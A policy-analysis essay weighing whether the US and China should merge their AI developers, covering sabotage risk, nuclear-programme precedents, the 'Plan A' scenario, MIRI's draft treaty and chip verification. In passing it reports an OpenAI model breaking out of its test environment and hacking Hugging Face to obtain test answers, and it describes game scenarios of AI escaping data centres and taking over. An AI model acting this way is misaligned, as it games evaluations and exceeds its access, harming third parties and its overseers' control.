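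The government could spread a national project across three distant data centres under the same management, each able to continue alone, which would bring the chance of missiles destroying all three back to 73%. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this general kind of resilience, so that attacking the AI industry would achieve too little to be tempting. But duplication would use up some of the chips that the merger was supposed to combine. The sites would also share software and staff, so one infiltrator or one piece of malicious code might damage all three. Separate companies have some unplanned protection against this because they use different systems and buy some of their equipment from different suppliers.

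The loss would also be greater for the United States. If an attack disabled one of three companies, the other two would keep the country near the frontier, but if it disabled a national project, the lead might disappear in a day. The government would probably treat such an attack as far more serious and retaliate harder. That gives China a reason to hesitate, but it also makes a small act of sabotage more likely to grow into a major crisis.

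The project would be most exposed during the merger, which Chinese analysts would probably notice before the new defences were finished. Chinese leaders might reasonably conclude that sabotage would never be easier. Harris and Harris want security in place before the United States pushes towards superintelligence. This would help, but building the secure site would also alert China to the coming push.

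If Chinese leaders were confident that the project would stop at the agreed level, they might put its chance of producing an American superintelligence at 20% instead of 90%. Even with one poorly protected site, the gain from sabotage would then be only 0.04, slightly less than the gain from sabotaging three companies in an open race. Inspections that gave them this confidence could therefore protect a project as effectively as guards and firewalls, but the two governments would need to arrange the inspections before or during the merger.

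### How governments treated rival nuclear programmes

The best historical evidence comes from governments that feared a rival's nuclear weapons. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would help limit China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials kept studying options, including air strikes and covert sabotage. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's first test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

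American officials had doubts about almost every term in the condition above. A State Department study had concluded in April 1964 that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, so the loss from waiting looked small. Officials were not sure they knew where all the important facilities were, and bombing the known ones would probably only delay the programme. They also feared a wider war. The United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

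Five years later, after Soviet and Chinese forces fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. By then China had a small arsenal. The Soviet Union didn't attack either, though the threat probably helped bring China back to border talks that autumn.

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, and destroyed it before it had begun operating. Iraq never got a bomb from the reactor, but the raid seems to have made its leaders want a bomb more. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in the Iraqi programme, later said that after the raid the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza has a poor reputation for accuracy, so the figures may be too high. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer,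 also describes Iraq as drifting towards the ability to make a bomb before the raid, and Saddam Hussein as beginning a determined secret effort afterwards. Inspectors uncovered most of that effort only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

This may be the most worrying precedent for a capability hold. Suppose the United States had merged its developers and sincerely intended to stop at a safe level. A Chinese attack meant to prevent a sprint could cause one, because it would strengthen the American officials who had wanted to race, and the government would probably move the work to hidden sites where inspectors could not follow it.

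*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found that governments were more likely to do so if they had previously fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The first and last conditions at least partly hold between the United States and China, whose troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The finding about autocracy suggests that a Chinese national AI project might be in more danger from the United States than an American one would be from China. If China merged its developers at Washington's request, Beijing would want some protection against this danger.

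The dataset covers attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, which limits its use as a guide to AI because the United States and China already have them. It is better evidence of when a government feels threatened enough to consider an attack than of whether it would dare to attack a nuclear power.

The strikes on Iran show how much a modern air force can achieve against a weaker opponent. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the American arsenal on two of them. An early American intelligence assessment was that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with international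 inspectors in July, and the inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, with aims well beyond the nuclear programme.

The attackers controlled the air over Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China would have these advantages over the other. Even so, destroying buildings was easier than establishing what remained, and the inspectors knew less after the strikes than before. A model, unlike uranium, can be copied to many places at once, so a government that bombed a rival's data centres might also be unable to tell whether the best model had survived elsewhere.

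The record also includes quieter operations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, mostly for reasons other than sabotage, and North Korea built several dozen. Governments seem willing to try to sabotage a dangerous programme even when they are unlikely to stop it, as the condition predicts when an operation has little downside for them.

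### Whether fear of sabotage could lead to a deal

Hendrycks and Khoja think this vulnerability could be useful. If each government knows the other can wreck its project, neither can count on winning, and both have a reason to prefer an agreement. A government could also threaten sabotage to obtain inspections instead of relying on spies. They see deterrence as a natural route to a verified agreement, because governments will not rush to develop inspection methods without a strong reason.

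MIRI finds the argument about inspections circular. China can credibly threaten to punish a breach only if it can detect one, and to detect one it needs the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other things, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be close to blackmail and the other side would resist it.

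The numbers also show a gap in the argument. Without sabotage, the United States can expect a 0.91 share of power if its project goes ahead. Sabotage with a 50% chance of working lowers this to 0.73. But a hold that kept today's balance would give the United States only 0.55, so it would still prefer to go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a similar objection from researchers at RAND. A government that stops voluntarily loses its project, which is also what it loses if the sabotage works, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

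The answer could also change if the sabotage itself does damage, such as wrecking equipment or causing a crisis that hurts the wider economy, or if a successful project might escape control. If losing control would leave the United States with nothing, then without sabotage the government should prefer a hold only if it puts the chance of losing control above about 42%. If sabotage has a 50% chance of working and also does damage worth 0.05, the threshold falls to about 30%. The threat of sabotage would therefore help persuade a government that was already fairly worried about its own AI, but would do little to persuade one that thought the AI was safe.

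Merging might strengthen this effect if both countries did it. Each government would have one project that the other could watch and damage, and each could see that the other was equally exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's project. If only the United States merged its developers, China would have less to lose, because its dozens of developers would be harder to stop.

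The two governments would also have to leave their projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI development so much that a rival sees the defences as a drastic escalation. But protection from foreign spies and saboteurs is one of the main reasons Americans give for wanting a national project, and Congress would probably refuse to fund one that China could still disable.

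## A deal between governments that leaves the companies separate

Premise 6 is that no easier route leads to the same two-party deal. The most detailed alternative is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's own team at the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, Washington and Beijing agree to slow AI down, while companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek stay separate and keep training models. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. American leaders make good choices throughout, and everyone else acts in their own interest.

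If Plan A could work, premise 6 is probably false, because the two governments could get their deal by controlling chips, without merging the companies that use them. The objections to the plan are serious, but most would apply equally to a deal between two national projects.

### How Plan A works

Without a deal, the companies in the story would build superintelligence in 2030, but the deal delays it to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

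Kokotajlo summed up the plan on 80,000 Hours in four principles. The first is to buy time by banning intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. The second is total research transparency. Companies would publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research data centres, but would keep customers' conversations and model weights secret.

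The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries reach about the same level. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two, because a slow-moving leader that publishes its methods is easy to catch up with.

The fourth is to make progress reversible. The world would keep building data centres during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more compute. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much about ten times as fast. Each government would therefore be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. New chips might stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada,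 where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would enforce a limit. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They would also find the existing chips, then move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

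With the chips in place, both governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same rate. The companies train models up to the ceiling and sell them. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, and begin a capability hold. The team thinks guards, monitoring and restricted network connections could contain AI at that level. If alignment remained unsolved in 2040, the hold would continue.

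Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Slow connections between a site's chips would make it very inefficient for training, so inspectors could know that it was only serving customers without reading their conversations.

This is a form of licensing in which each country would regulate its own companies and the rival's auditors would check the results. The chipmaking countries would also have to take part, and in the story most major countries join within a year or two.

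### Why the companies stay separate

The same group's *AI 2027* had the United States merge its developers and sign a treaty only after superintelligence. In Plan A, the deal comes roughly a decade before superintelligence. Kokotajlo now sees a merger as a danger to avoid. In August 2026, on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, he argued that even several companies are "a monopoly waiting to happen" if they are all in one country, because that country's government could nationalise them and put one person in charge of all the AI. He wants more frontier developers, in more countries.

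This seems to conflict with the arithmetic that favours fewer parties. Plan A addresses this by making a breakout slower and easier to see. A company that is six months ahead might gain overwhelming power during an intelligence explosion, but at an ordinary pace of research it would only have a somewhat better product. If logs from every research data centre appear online in real time, rivals might also notice a breach within a week. By the earlier formula, ten equal developers would each need a discount factor of at least 0.9 a week, or about 0.004 a year, so even a very impatient company would have reason to comply. This assumes that someone then stops the company that cheated, which its own government could do by cutting off its chips.

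Kokotajlo prefers public logs to monthly visits from auditors, because a company could race between visits or pass off forbidden training as alignment research. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He also thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. If governments dropped it, the case for many developers would be weaker, because each company would again have secrets that others had to guess at.

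Keeping the companies separate might also protect citizens less than the team hopes. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that governments would have physical access to almost everything people and businesses do with AI. The plan guarantees that data centres keep no record of users' conversations, but only for computing equivalent to 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a unit of compute. It allows a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for up to 100 million H100s, and no guarantee for up to 100 billion. Kokotajlo replied below the essay that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled the best AI. His comparison is fair, but two governments that could inspect everything might drop the privacy rules and keep the rest.

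Kokotajlo's team has tried out the idea in about ten tabletop games that began with both countries already interested in a deal like Plan A. In one, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The players made this up, so it is poor evidence of what real leaders would do, but it shows why the team distrusts an arrangement in which two people control all frontier AI, as they might if each country had a national project.

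### Chips that nobody can find

A country might sign the deal and secretly build superintelligence with undeclared chips. Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress. The records of chipmakers and their customers would help inspectors trace the rest. According to Alexander, the team thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of all existing chips. The team calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

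Smuggling makes the 98.5% figure look optimistic for China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even if inspectors found every legally obtained chip, they would have to find about 95% of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5% overall. Sales records would be least useful for finding the smuggled chips. If inspectors missed half of them, about a sixth of China's compute would remain hidden, though many may be in large data centres that are hard to hide.

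Kokotajlo's rule about compute and speed gives a rough idea of the difference this would make. If a country using all its chips needed one more year to build superintelligence, it would need about seven years with 1.5% of them and a little over two with a sixth of them. With 5% of them, research would run at about 24% of its previous speed, whereas *AI 2027* assumed 5%. A hidden project could also use every method that the open projects published.

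Kokotajlo argues that secret projects don't make a deal pointless. If a hidden project with 1.5% of a country's chips could finish in two years, the same country could finish in about three months with all of them. Anyone who fears small secret projects should therefore fear an open race even more. This is a strong reason to prefer a deal that some projects evade to no deal, although it doesn't show that such a deal would last ten years.

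Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the team's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run spread across different places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

Merging the developers would do little to help find smuggled chips, because a company's new owner can only take over chips that the company admits to having. China's government would need a reliable register of chips, which Kokotajlo worries it may not have. If Beijing wanted a deal but couldn't account for its chips, Washington would suspect a secret project, and the deal might fail even though both governments were sincere.

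### A deal with few rules

*total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control agreement in which the two countries regulate AI jointly so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement is incomplete because the plan explains how each government would see what the other was doing and how each could destroy the other's chips, but not how they would decide which kinds of training to forbid.

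The essay takes an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it because they can no longer test a model fully before people use it, while Chinese regulators think it is safe. The president phones Xi, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In general, the countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with more weight given to those that have more bargaining power.

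The essay objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system was meant to do. A government would be reluctant to let its rival cripple its economy without first knowing how the two would settle disagreements. Either side might also destroy the other's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety, as China might if its economy depended less on AI than America's did. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but a government would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous.

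Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. On 80,000 Hours he compared the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact and planned the war together. The comparison helps illustrate the day-to-day work, but the allies had a common enemy, and neither gave the other the means to wreck its economy.

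This is probably the most serious gap in Plan A. Merging the companies would not fill it, because two national projects would also need rules on what they could train, and the governments would have the same reasons to disagree about those rules.

### Who would accept it

The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. By August, Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18%, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the test's answers. He had also lowered his estimate of the chance that the United States would not slow down at all, from 30% to 20%. Even if Plan A did happen, he would put the chance of a catastrophe at about 15%.

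China's interest in a deal depends on what its leaders believe. Kokotajlo thinks they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect to win in the long run, and that they won't want a deal while they hold both views. They might change their minds after more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, or if they decided that American compute would keep them behind. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that they will decide compute would keep them behind. China leads in batteries, electricity, robots and many other industries. It is confident and about eight months behind in AI, so it may not think it needs such an intrusive agreement.

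Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more. The country that is behind usually wants a deal more than the one that is ahead, so each change in the lead could make one government more willing to sign and the other less. Plan A tries to make the terms acceptable to both. Alexander says China would welcome an enforced tie, while Kokotajlo stresses that the United States would keep its lead in compute. Both can be right, because the tie is in capability rather than compute, but Chinese negotiators would surely ask why the United States needed the extra chips.

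The scenario predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose the plan in Washington and invent reasons why it is bad for America, as the blogger hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary*. This soon looked too pessimistic. About 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for the government to have the power to slow AI development and coordinate a slowdown with other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. When the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September, the president refused. But a company gives up much less by supporting a slowdown than by publishing its training methods, and the companies may well fight publication. As hardlyworking1 also points out, the scenario assumes that the United States makes good decisions, so it offers little guidance on how to persuade a government that doesn't want the deal.

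A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement challenged the idea of leaving the companies separate more directly. The reader argued that if politicians came to believe superintelligence was near and dangerous, they would not leave it in private hands. Candidates would compete to offer dramatic solutions, and taking over unpopular companies would be the simplest one. On this view, a deal with China can't coexist with privately owned frontier developers.

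The reader may be right that a government worried enough to make a deal would also take over its developers, but that wouldn't show that the deal depends on the takeover. In June, Washington had already forced a company to withdraw its best models without owning any of the company. A government could also own its developers without merging them.

### A stricter draft from MIRI

MIRI published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would stop frontier training until people could develop superintelligence safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's proposal for an international project, and monitor runs above 10^22.

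The draft would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a registered and monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at about 40% of full speed would take five years to reach the training limit. The coalition would restrict research into more capable AI methods as well, because better methods would let developers do more with the same number of operations.

MIRI's draft requires chips to be gathered at monitored sites but does not merge their owners into one organisation. Companies could keep running existing models for customers. A national project would have little to do, since neither country could train a frontier model.

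The draft acknowledges that under the deal, countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, companies and investors would lose a lot of money, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments would also gain powers that they could abuse, though the draft says this danger would be smaller than on the current path.

Kokotajlo's team calls this kind of plan a shutdown, or Plan S, and disagrees with its supporters mainly about how long a deal can last. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years and the START treaties a few decades. If a shutdown is likely to collapse, the team would rather use the time to build AI that can help with alignment. In about two of its games, the players only restricted compute and made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then ended the restrictions, and the AI took over. These games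 illustrate the outcome the team fears, but they don't show how likely it is.

Plan A has its own problem if the deal collapses, because it lets countries build many more data centres in the meantime. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares them to dry tinder. Larsen accepts that building them is wise only if secret projects are a serious threat, verification works, and the governments can reliably destroy the new chips when the deal ends. If any of these conditions is false, MIRI's freeze would be safer. Neither plan requires a merger, which counts against premise 6 whichever plan is better.

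### Merging, negotiating or regulating first

Under the merger proposal, each government would reorganise its developers before negotiating, risking alarm in the rival country. In Plan A, the governments negotiate first (in 2029 in the story) and then regulate their companies under the deal. This avoids the alarm a merger could cause, but the companies can keep racing during the talks.

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown a third sequence, in which the United States regulates AI at home and then asks China to match it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo helped change his mind by arguing that the team had accepted too much of Washington's story about a race with China. Many Americans want regulation whatever China does. Kokotajlo also thinks Chinese officials would take the United States more seriously if it had already made sacrifices of its own. He sees a 50% chance that AI research will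 be fully automated by the end of 2028, so a government that waited for a treaty might run out of time.

One of his proposals would limit the share of compute that companies spend on research and training. He thinks frontier developers spend perhaps half of their compute this way, and he would cut this to 20% and leave the rest for customers. He guesses that progress would slow by 25–50%. His rule about compute and speed gives a similar answer, since two-fifths as much compute would make research about 35% slower.

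The drawback is that China could catch up. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. The table shows how long the United States would stay ahead both if China kept its pace and if China slowed half as much as the United States because it had fewer American advances to copy.

| American slowdown | China keeps its pace | China slows half as much |
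|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28 months | 56 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 28 months |

Kokotajlo would open talks at the same time and aim to settle China's matching rules within four weeks. Even at half speed, the United States would lose only about two weeks of its lead in that time. If the talks went on for a year without success, it would lose six months, nearly its whole lead, and the president would come under great pressure to drop the rule.

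Regulating first still looks like the best of the three. A government that wanted to dominate China would be unlikely to slow its own companies before China had promised anything, so the rule would be far better evidence of American intentions than a merger. It would also be much easier to undo if China refused to follow. The main difficulty is getting started, because the plan would use up the lead that President Trump wants to protect.

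### What merging could still add

Security is the most common argument for a merger, but Plan A would also guard the licensed data centres. Merging has a clearer advantage in keeping research methods secret, because under Plan A every country and every hidden project could learn from what the companies published. A government that considered this the greatest danger might prefer one employer, a small staff and strict secrecy. But it would lose the openness that is supposed to reassure China and let outside scientists find mistakes, so it would need another way to do both.

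A very short timetable could also favour merging. Plan A's monitoring equipment is a year or two away, and the governments might discover that they had only months. They could switch the chips off, which is easy to check and needs no merger, but if they wanted to keep some AI running for safety research, one project in each country, with inspectors from the other in the building, might work until the equipment was ready. A merger also takes months, so this would help only if a government had prepared the legal powers and the site beforehand.

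### What the two governments did in 2026

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI without first merging their developers. Trump and Xi left their September summit with the planned Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, a meeting in Shenzhen produced a statement on military decisions. By early December, neither the dialogue nor the Shenzhen meeting had led to a capability hold.

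This is good evidence that the two countries can open negotiations while their companies remain separate. It is weaker evidence that they could carry out a hold that way, because they have agreed on little that depends on the companies. A government can make promises about its armed forces without consulting OpenAI or DeepSeek.

A military promise is also hard to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Large data centres are easier to inspect. Harack argues that researching verification now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. The two governments could fund this research whether or not they had decided to slow down.

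The incident channel may be more useful for a hold. In the roughly 100 games that Kokotajlo's team has run, American and Chinese leaders quite often agreed to shut AI down after something went badly wrong, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. A working channel might help them act sooner. But each government would first have to hear about the incident from the company, which might want to keep it quiet. A national project would report to the government directly, although the government could itself hide the incident.

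The United States also tightened its chip controls in November, the month of the Shenzhen meeting. If the controls work, Chinese leaders may decide that they can't catch up, which is one of the two reasons Kokotajlo gives for China to want a deal. But if the controls push Chinese companies towards smugglers, Beijing will know even less about where its chips are. Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely so far, and that Washington should either enforce them properly or repeal them.
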